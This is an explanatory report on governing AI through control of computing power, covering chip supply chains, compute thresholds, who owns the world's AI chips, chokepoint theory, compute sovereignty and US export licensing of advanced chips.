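# Control of AI computing power across borders and who holds power over advanced AI

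## AI computing power and the points where it can be controlled

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It comes mainly from specialised chips. A handful of companies design these chips, and one company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them. Whoever controls access to the chips has some influence over who builds the strongest AI and who can use it. Compute control is any means of monitoring, allocating, restricting or stopping the use of AI chips.

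Some controls on AI computing power already exist. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, choose their customers. Other controls are still proposals, including chips that would block forbidden computations and treaties under which states would open their chips to inspection. All of these controls work at control points, places in the supply or use of chips where one actor can grant or refuse access.

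### Chips, data centres, training and inference

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs a very large number of simple arithmetic operations at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from chips for drawing computer graphics. Google and Amazon have their own lines, called TPU and Trainium. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI.

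A data centre is an industrial building that houses AI chips, along with the power supply, cooling and fast networking that let thousands of them work on one problem. The site that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI puts the site's power capacity at about 1.1 gigawatts and its capital cost at $35 billion.

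During training, a model learns from large amounts of data by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. One training run takes far more compute than one inference, but popular models perform inference for hundreds of millions of people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that most AI compute went to inference; Amazon's cloud division had put inference at 90% of its workload. Leading developers divide their compute differently. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for inference and half for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

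Controls on computing power work better on training than on inference. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes many thousands of connected chips, while a single copy may run on a few dozen. Someone who steals or downloads the weights can therefore use the model on hardware that no regulator would notice. Sastry and colleagues see this as a reason to regulate development as well as use. It also means that controls on large clusters do little about a dangerous model once its weights have been stolen or released.

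### Counting FLOP

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. To estimate the total for a training run, one multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by the fraction of that speed they sustain in practice, and by the running time in seconds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's peak as 1,979 teraFLOP per second, or 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations, when it works with 8-bit numbers. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 H100s for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) and they sustain a third of their peak, which is an assumption for the sake of the example:

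20,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × ⅓ × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A site the size of New Carlisle, on the same assumption, would get through this in about two and a half days.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation or computing capacity above which a rule applies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set both kinds. It required American developers to notify the government of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models that learn mainly from biological sequence data. It also required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 50,000 H100s running at their peak 8-bit speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set a lower threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for extra duties on general-purpose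 models.

Compute thresholds become outdated quickly. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ operations. By mid-2026 the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, had used about 5 × 10²⁶ by Epoch AI's estimate, and the training compute of frontier language models had been growing about fivefold a year since 2020. As compute grows, a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models, while better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, so some worrying models fall below it. Whether a cluster exceeds a capacity threshold can also depend on which number format the rule names, because most chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. One remedy is to multiply operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026)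 lists this measure, called "total processing performance", among the possible metrics.

### Four properties and three functions

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, made an early and full case for governing AI through compute. They argued that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is concentrated. They rated compute high on all four properties, and data, algorithms and human talent high on none. Later evidence supports some of these claims better than others.

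The largest AI data centres can be detected because their cooling equipment shows up on satellite images and their construction leaves permit records. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Epoch AI had found more than 60 very large AI data centres, built or under construction, with about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. A search that included smaller sites would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at around 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s. By the arithmetic above, a site of that size could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in six months, so a developer could cross the old American threshold at a site that satellites might miss. Even when a site is detected, satellite images and permits do not show what its chips are computing.

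Unlike ideas, chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. While one customer is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can. A published algorithm can be copied for free, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. But the power to exclude others from a chip belongs to whoever possesses it, so a manufacturer loses that power when it sells the chip, unless it designed some remote control into the hardware.

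Chips are also easy to count, and their speeds appear on data sheets, but how to interpret the count is less settled. Inference depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, which a FLOP figure leaves out. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A regulator who tracked only 8-bit compute would have badly underestimated the growth in what the world's chips could do.

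Sastry and colleagues distinguished three functions that control over compute can serve. Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI, which could be improved by a registry of chips or a duty on cloud companies to report very large customers. Allocation means influencing which systems get built, when and by whom, for example through subsidised access for universities or export restrictions. Enforcement is the ability to respond to broken rules, and their examples include limiting the networking between chips and requiring several parties to consent to a training run. The functions overlap, since a government that refuses chips to a firm for breaking a safety rule is using allocation to enforce. Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which of these mechanisms, if any, would be desirable, and they listed the concentration of power among the dangers.

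### Signed evidence from hardware

Several proposals for visibility and enforcement rely on evidence from the chip itself and use three ideas from cryptography to authenticate it. A digital signature is a number that a signer computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. An attestation is a statement that a device signs about its identity, software or activity. It usually includes a fresh random number from whoever requested it, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one. The root of trust is the hardware component and keys that a device's attestations ultimately depend on. It typically includes a secret key fixed in the silicon and a small piece of permanent code that checks other software before it starts. The manufacturer signs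 the matching public key to vouch that the chip is genuine. A valid signature shows which key signed a statement, but the statement can still be false if a thief has extracted the key or the manufacturer has vouched for a false one.

### From the lithography machine to the user

The chip supply chain starts with lithography, which uses light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Its most important customer is TSMC of Taiwan, which makes the logic die, the part of the chip that does the computing. In 2020, TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at the 10-nanometre grade and finer, and Samsung had the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in July 2026 that TSMC still makes almost all advanced logic chips.

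A bare die is of little use for AI without very fast memory next to it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States are the three makers of this high-bandwidth memory. Advanced packaging joins the memory to the logic die. TSMC dominates this step too, and its CoWoS process has no rival at comparable scale. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging in Taiwan, which Epoch AI used to track them around the world through customs records. A bottleneck like this makes chips easier to track even when nobody uses it to block supply.

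Chip design is a separate business from manufacturing. Nvidia and AMD employ tens of thousands of people and spend a year or more on a leading chip before they send the files to a factory, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at over 90%, excluding the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Voronoi's *Ranked*, which includes those chips, puts Nvidia's share of new AI compute shipped in the last quarter of 2025 at 65.5%, compared with about 22% for Google, about 5% each for AMD and Amazon, and 3% for the Chinese company Huawei. Google's share has grown since. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter.

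Huawei is the main hope for a Chinese chip supply chain that doesn't depend on foreign companies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory. Memory makers are evidently also a control point, though they get much less attention than ASML or TSMC.

Most chips go from their designers to a few very large buyers, and many developers then rent them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest cloud companies and, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, almost certainly the three largest for AI as well. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Google also develops its own frontier models, so it competes with Anthropic as well as supplying it.

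### Who owns the chips

Estimates of who owns AI computing power count chips in H100-equivalents, converting each chip into H100s by its peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

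Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's world total of 20.2 million "frontier AI chips", which matches the institute's total in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller firms and unknown owners, so there could be clusters that no government has recorded.

The Chinese figure of 1.12 million H100-equivalents is the least certain. Epoch AI published it in early April 2026 as a share of just over 5%, without counting smuggled chips. At the end of that month, Epoch AI added smuggled Nvidia chips to its ownership data, with a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Including the median raises China's share to about 9%. Other counts differ because they measure different things. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute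 Does China Have?*, for example, includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad and estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million).

| What the figure measures | China's share of the world total | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that Chinese companies own, end of 2025, without smuggled chips | just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Compute that has ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made chips | about 10% | Epoch AI |
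| Compute that China can use, including smuggled chips and rented cloud capacity | about 12.5% | ChinaTalk |
| Number of AI chips, whatever their speed | about 18% | Epoch AI, as reported by 何 |

The United States has received 72% of AI compute since 2022, and 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026. For control, the difference between owning compute and using it matters more than the exact percentages. A Chinese firm that rents chips abroad can use them only as long as the owner and the owner's government allow it. American developers depend on the owners of the chips they rent in a similar way. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, but Epoch AI finds that they owned very little of this compute.

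The location of a company's headquarters does not settle which government has power over its chips. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and record separately where firms have their headquarters and where the work takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while work done in Vietnam accounts for four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a firm's headquarters nor its work in a country amounts to government control by itself.

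Designing a control means choosing where along this chain to apply it. A rule for chip factories would involve very few firms and would soon cover most AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute sold each quarter is doubling every nine months. At that pace, chips sold over the next twelve months will make up about 60% of all AI compute by the end of that period. But the rule would not cover the millions of chips already sold or show what buyers do with new ones. Cloud companies are much better placed to see how chips are used, but they can monitor only the chips they rent out, and several of the largest owners also develop AI, so they would be monitoring themselves.

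## What kinds of power control over compute gives

Control over compute can mean the power to deny access to chips, observe what people do with them, allocate scarce capacity, write the rules, or stop a running system. These five powers subdivide what Sastry and colleagues called visibility, allocation and enforcement. Neither owning chips nor having them on one's territory brings all five.

### The five powers

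Denying access means keeping a particular person, firm or country from buying chips or renting time on them. A company can do this without owning any AI chips. If ASML refuses to sell its lithography machines to a factory, the factory cannot print the finest circuits, and its would-be customers cannot get chips that need them. Denial works best before a sale, because afterward the seller can only refuse to sell more.

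Observing use means learning who is computing what. The company that operates a data centre knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, though it may know little about the content of their work. The state where the data centre is located can see the building and how much electricity it uses. To learn more, the state needs a law that lets it inspect the site or demand records.

When chips are scarce, whoever allocates them decides how many each developer gets and when, and can harm a developer just by making it wait. Anthropic rents much of its compute from Google, which could in principle favour its own models when capacity runs short.

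Writing the rules means deciding which uses of compute are lawful and what developers must report. The European Union can do this even though European cloud companies are small by world standards. Its AI Act applies to models that companies offer in Europe, wherever they trained them, so its power comes from the size of the European market. However, Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that if the rule-makers have no compute, whoever controls the hardware can disregard their rules when they matter most. It recommends that smaller states pool some capacity of their own.

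Stopping a system means ending a computation already under way. The operator can do this from a keyboard, and the state where the data center is located can send the police or cut the electricity. The manufacturer of an ordinary chip cannot stop the computation. An investment fund that owns the chips and has leased them to the operator usually cannot either, because it has almost no say over their use until the lease ends.

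### Weaponised interdependence

A theory from international relations explains why a few states have so much power to deny and to observe. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes the world economy as a set of networks of connected nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges. Newcomers tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most ties, because a service with many users is worth more to each of them, so a few nodes become hubs. Businesses build the hubs for efficiency, and the governments with authority over them later discover that they can use the hubs against other states.

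A state that controls a hub can use it in two ways. It can gather information that passes through the hub, which is called the panopticon effect after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else. It can also limit or penalise others' use of the hub, which is called the chokepoint effect. Both effects require physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to exploit it.

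Farrell and Newman's two case studies show why the second requirement matters. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels, carries payment instructions between some 11,000 financial institutions. When the United States and its European allies agreed, they could both read SWIFT's data and cut countries off from the system. The United States could get information from the big American internet companies without asking any ally, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off from the internet.

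The chip supply chain also has hubs, and they fall under several governments. The United States has jurisdiction over Nvidia and the largest cloud companies, Taiwan over most of TSMC's factories, and the Netherlands over ASML. The United States needs Dutch cooperation, or some way to bind ASML by American law, to stop a country from buying advanced chips and also from making its own.

Control over chips is also a weaker chokepoint than control over payment messages in one respect, because a chip works for years after delivery without passing through any hub again. A bank needs SWIFT for every transfer, so exclusion hurts it immediately. Denying a country new chips slows the growth of its compute but doesn't reduce what it already has. This still matters because the world's compute is growing so fast. If chips sold over the next year come to make up 60% of the world total, a country that has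 10% of the world's compute today and gets no new supply would end the year with 4%. Cloud computing is more like SWIFT, since the customer depends on the provider continuously.

The panopticon effect is strong in cloud computing but weak in chip production, because a chip designer knows who bought its chips, while only the operator can see how they are used. The United States has jurisdiction over most of the large operators, but it has not always kept the institutions it needs to use that jurisdiction. For example, the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110 lapsed when President Trump revoked the order.

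In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) proposes a stricter test for a chokepoint. One country or a group of close allies must hold nearly the whole market, substitutes must be unavailable in the short term, and the country must be able to hurt its target much more than itself. Fishman considers AI chips a chokepoint because Nvidia has more than 85% of the market. Nvidia's share is much lower in Voronoi's count, which includes Google's and Amazon's own chips, but American designers together still have about 97%. The national share is what matters for a government's power.

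The third condition is harder to meet because China controls a chokepoint too. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that many electronic and military products need. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Fishman cites an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that losing 30% of the supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would cost the American economy more than $600 billion. The United States can therefore deny chips to China only as far as it is willing to risk losing rare earths.

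### One data centre and four countries

Suppose a French cloud company runs a data centre in Kenya. It owns the chips, which an American company designed, and it rents several thousand of them to a Brazilian developer training a model. The table shows who could do what, assuming the chips have no remote controls.

| Power | Who can exercise it directly | Which states must act through a company |
|---|---|---|
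| Deny access | Operator (to customers); designer (new chips only); Kenya (site and electricity) | France, United States, Brazil |
| Observe use | Customer (fully); operator (partly); Kenya (building and electricity demand) | France, Brazil |
| Allocate capacity | Operator (among customers); designer (among cloud companies) | Kenya, France, United States |
| Write the rules | Each of the four states, for the conduct it governs; operator (by contract) | None |
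| Stop the training run | Operator; customer; Kenya (by force or by cutting the electricity) | France, Brazil |

American power in this example is greatest before the chips leave the factory. Afterwards, the chip designer can withhold replacements and support, but it cannot see the Brazilian model or halt its training. Brazil is in an even weaker position, because it can forbid its developer to train the model but cannot make anyone supply the chips.

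France may also order the operator to end the training run while Kenya orders it to continue, and both orders would have a recognised basis in international law. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that a state may claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over what its nationals, including its companies, do abroad. Whether a claim gives the state actual control depends on its power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the governments.

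A state can stop a data centre on its territory, but it cannot necessarily keep it running. Kenya has police at the site, while France can reach the company's directors and bank accounts. If staff in Paris administer the machines, they can end the run in seconds, and Kenyan police would find it very hard to restart it without the staff's passwords.

### How countries stand

Compute sovereignty is a state's ability to obtain and use AI compute without another state or a foreign firm being able to stop it. In *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu divide it into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. They examined nine public cloud companies that together hold about 70% of the world market and found that a country can do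 well at one level and badly at another.

Few countries do well even at the first level. The team counted 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, interconnected data centres, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had AI chips, and only 24 of those countries had chips suitable for training. At the third level, almost everyone depends on the United States. Only the United States and China have domestic chip suppliers, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, and American companies supply over 95% of the chips. The cloud region counts leave out government supercomputers and the private data centres of companies such as Meta, so they measure what customers can rent and may understate what a state possesses.

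Richardson and colleagues examined who runs the data centres, which bears more directly on the power to observe and to stop. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, with $360 billion of investment. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the investment value, and 56% of the value of projects with reported AI uses. Domestic operators could be confirmed for only 11% of the value. Assuming that investment is proportional to compute and that 54% of the world's capacity is on American soil, they estimated the share that American law might reach:

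0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

With the AI figure of 56%, the result is 80%. This may be too low for AI chips, because the 54% covers data centres of all kinds. Epoch AI's estimate that the United States received 72% of AI compute since 2022 would raise the result to about 88%. On the other hand, the data end in the third quarter of 2024, Chinese projects are under-reported in public sources, and 36% of the investment value had no known operator. The figures also measure possible legal claims, not the ability to stop a machine in another country.

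Governments can buy products that promise more independence. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed "sovereign" services from Nvidia, OpenAI and the three big American cloud companies. These services increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but they often just change the form of a country's dependence. A ministry that buys an Nvidia system and runs it in its own building gains the power to observe and stop its use, but still relies on Nvidia for the next generation of chips.

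### From compute to power over AI

Holding these powers over chips gives a state power over advanced AI only if several further things are true. The argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI requires large amounts of compute.
2. Those who lose access to chips cannot soon find a substitute.
3. Control over chips lasts long enough to affect who leads in AI.
4. Losing access leaves a developer or a state with weaker AI than it would otherwise have.

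Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that if strong export controls on chips preserved the American lead, the US government could govern frontier AI through domestic regulation alone, at least for a time. They add that this would require American developers to have very strong security to keep others from stealing their model weights.

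#### Better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency is the main challenge to the first premise. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, put the improvement at about 400% a year, a fivefold gain from the same compute. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 2 × 10²⁵ in a year and 4 × 10²⁴ in two. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present capability in just under three years.

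By then the leader will have advanced too. It can use the same algorithms, and its training compute also grows about fivefold a year. A developer with fixed compute gains a factor of five in effective compute each year from better algorithms, while the leader gains a factor of twenty-five from algorithms and chips together. Efficiency gains therefore undermine any attempt to keep a particular capability out of reach permanently, but they interfere much less with an attempt to stay ahead, provided that extra compute keeps producing better models.

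#### Chinese chips

The second premise has held up well for the quantity of chips, since Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. But China has shown that it would rather accept a shortage than depend on American suppliers. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts how the Trump administration allowed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, to resume in 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials then told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later the country's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

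Washington relaxed its restrictions again in early 2026, but no Nvidia chips had reached China by mid-May, partly because Chinese law now favoured domestic producers, according to Modern Diplomacy's *The Weaponisation of Supply Chains*. This shows that a supplier cannot build up leverage over a buyer who refuses to become dependent, and that a guaranteed home market gives Huawei the revenue to improve, though it does not show that Huawei can replace Nvidia.

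#### How long control lasts

Farrell and Newman claim only that hubs resist change in the short to medium term. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by developing wireless. After the West imposed financial sanctions on Russia in 2014, China built its own payment system, CIPS. Fishman reports that it now has about 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries. It does not rival the dollar, but it could grow quickly if China lost access to dollar payments. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* similarly argues that smaller countries with scarce minerals or cheap energy may be able to use their leverage only once before AI companies find other suppliers.

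The leverage lasts longer when the product is harder to replace. American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year of the Covid-19 outbreak, whereas a typical rare-earth mine takes nine years to reach production. EUV lithography is closer to rare-earth mining than to mask-making in how long a replacement would take.

A country that uses its power to deny technology also loses that power sooner. Fishman illustrates this dilemma with Taiwan. If Washington wants to deter an invasion, it should let China grow more dependent on American technology and threaten to cut off the supply. But to weaken China's military before any invasion, it should withhold the technology now and accept that China will start looking for substitutes.

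#### Copied capabilities

The fourth premise has been challenged the most. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that was competitive with leading American ones and far cheaper to run. Phenomenal World argues that defenders of export controls must accept either that the controls worked and Chinese developers did not need American chips, or that DeepSeek obtained the chips anyway and the controls failed. There is a third possibility, because controls can slow a developer without stopping it. Measuring that effect would require knowing what DeepSeek would have built with more chips, which nobody can observe.

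Chinese developers can also make up for a lack of compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A November report by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to distillation. It cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the outputs of American models. If that is right, control over chips achieves little without control over who may query the best models. However, distillation requires a stronger model to copy, so distillation alone can bring a developer close to the leader but not past it.

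A model close to the most advanced ones may be enough to give a country dangerous capabilities. The chairmen's report describes a recent open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, from Zhipu, a Chinese company under American trade restrictions. In September 2026 an American developer reported that this model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. The developer judged it comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The comparison comes from a competitor of Zhipu and appears in a report that argues for stronger measures against China. However, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also identified Zhipu's model as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. In cyber operations, denying chips to China seems to have given the United States a lead of months at most.

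#### Chinese models on American chips

American companies' use of Chinese models shows that secure American control of chips does not guarantee American influence over AI. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, reported for The Record that startups and large companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports the investigation's findings that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and that DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything.

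American firms and the American government hold all five powers over the compute in these cases. Alibaba cannot observe Airbnb's use of Qwen or switch it off. It does influence how the model behaves, since it chose the training data and methods, and it has a say over future versions. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

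The chairmen compare the situation to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to remove from American networks. The evidence from the companies is less alarming. DoorDash estimated that it would take six months to replace one model it had embedded in a larger system. The chairmen also recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Controls on chips would not enforce that rule, because it applies to software.

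#### What more compute still buys

Defenders of compute control can accept much of this and still argue that the number of chips matters. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a nation's power to depend on both the capability of its AI systems and the number of chips it has to run them. Suppose two countries have the same model and each copy needs 40 chips. A country with 4 million chips can run 100,000 copies, and one with 400,000 can run 10,000. If AI agents do the work of skilled employees, the first country gains ten times as many workers as the second, even if the model's weights are public.

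More compute also appears to produce better models, though the evidence is indirect. Developers keep increasing the size of their training runs at great expense, and buyers in China have taken legal risks to obtain smuggled chips. They would be unlikely to do so if clever algorithms and copied model outputs could adequately replace compute.

The reply is much weaker for harms that need only a few copies of a model. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports the chairmen cite, the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool running on a DeepSeek model. An attack like this needs so little compute that export controls and limits on large clusters would hardly affect it.

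Denying chips therefore works better for limiting how much AI a rival can deploy than for keeping a dangerous capability from spreading. Safety rules for large training runs depend more on the power to observe those runs and stop them. It is still an open question whether a control can be designed to give its holder enough of those two powers without also letting the holder decide how much compute everyone else may have.

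## Export licences and control by a single state

The United States has the world's most extensive controls on AI chips, and it makes the rules for them alone. A company needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to supply advanced chips to many foreign buyers. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the government designed a worldwide system of chip quotas, dropped it two days before companies had to comply, and reopened sales to China with conditions. It then began to require licences for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms.

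### How American law applies abroad

Most AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. American law still applies to them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on equipment derived from either. All advanced chip factories use American design software and manufacturing tools, so the rule covers nearly every advanced chip, whoever designed it.

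In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 companies in all, to its Entity List of foreign firms that face special licence requirements, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a bulletin by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, then needed an American licence to send these companies the chips they had designed. American controls can also apply to chips that no American company designed or sold. In May 2025 BIS warned that even using certain Ascend chips from Huawei could break American law, with imprisonment among the possible penalties, according to the firm's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

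After the first sale, later shipments and transfers may each need their own licence, even when everyone involved is foreign. If a Singapore server maker ships Nvidia chips to Malaysia, the shipment is a re-export under American law. If the Malaysian buyer then passes them to another company in the same city, that is an in-country transfer. The chips therefore remain subject to American law for as long as they work, though BIS may not know where they are.

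An applicant's chance of getting a licence depends largely on how BIS reviews the application. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant has a very good reason. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application and can approve it, refuse it or add conditions.

Since November 2023, a sale has also needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including China and Iran. A sale to a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary therefore needs a licence, while a sale to a locally owned Singapore firm might not. Without this rule, a Chinese company could buy chips through an office in any unrestricted country.

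BIS can examine a foreign company in advance and may declare it a validated end user. Exporters can then ship to it under one general authorisation instead of many separate licences. BIS extended the scheme to data centres in October 2024. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country's government must also assure the United States that the technology will be safe and secure. Unlike an ordinary licence, which covers particular shipments, validated status covers a facility, so BIS can attach conditions to how the facility operates, and the operator has reason to comply for as long as it wants more chips.

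### The quotas of January 2025

The Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in its last days in office. The framework required a licence for advanced chips going almost anywhere and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could receive chips with few limits, while countries under arms embargoes remained almost shut out. Every other country had a cap of 790 million units of total processing performance (speed times bit length) for 2025 to 2027. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units (1,979 × 8), so the cap came to about 50,000 H100s per country.

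Validated end users had allowances outside the cap. An American cloud company with the broadest form of this status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors and establishes new* (2025) explains that the framework also controlled the unpublished weights of closed models.

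This would have put the American government in charge of allocating compute to most countries. A middle-tier country that wanted a very large data centre would often have found it easiest to host an American cloud company, which would have left a foreign firm with the power to observe and stop computations. But the published formula would also have limited the American government, because Poland or India could have calculated its quota in advance and would not have had to bargain over every shipment below it.

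Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, amid protests from industry and American allies, BIS announced that it would rescind the framework and would not enforce it in the meantime. It promised a replacement but gave few details, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and was still there in mid-2026 (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, 2026). The caps therefore never limited anyone, and officials could again treat each country differently.

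### Conditional sales to China

According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the American government. BIS put the policy into force on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The revision replaced the presumption of denial for China and Macau with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

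For each chip model, the total processing performance shipped to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what American customers have received for use in the United States, counted from the model's launch to the date of the application. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could receive 500,000, or a third of the two countries' combined total. Once American customers move to newer chips, the cap on the old model stops rising. The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or use up foundry capacity that American customers need. These conditions preserve an American lead in each model, but they don't cover chips that China makes itself or smuggles in.

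The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. A chip export licence can thus restrict what happens to models trained on the chip. BIS may check the exporter's certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but it has no inspectors inside Chinese data centres.

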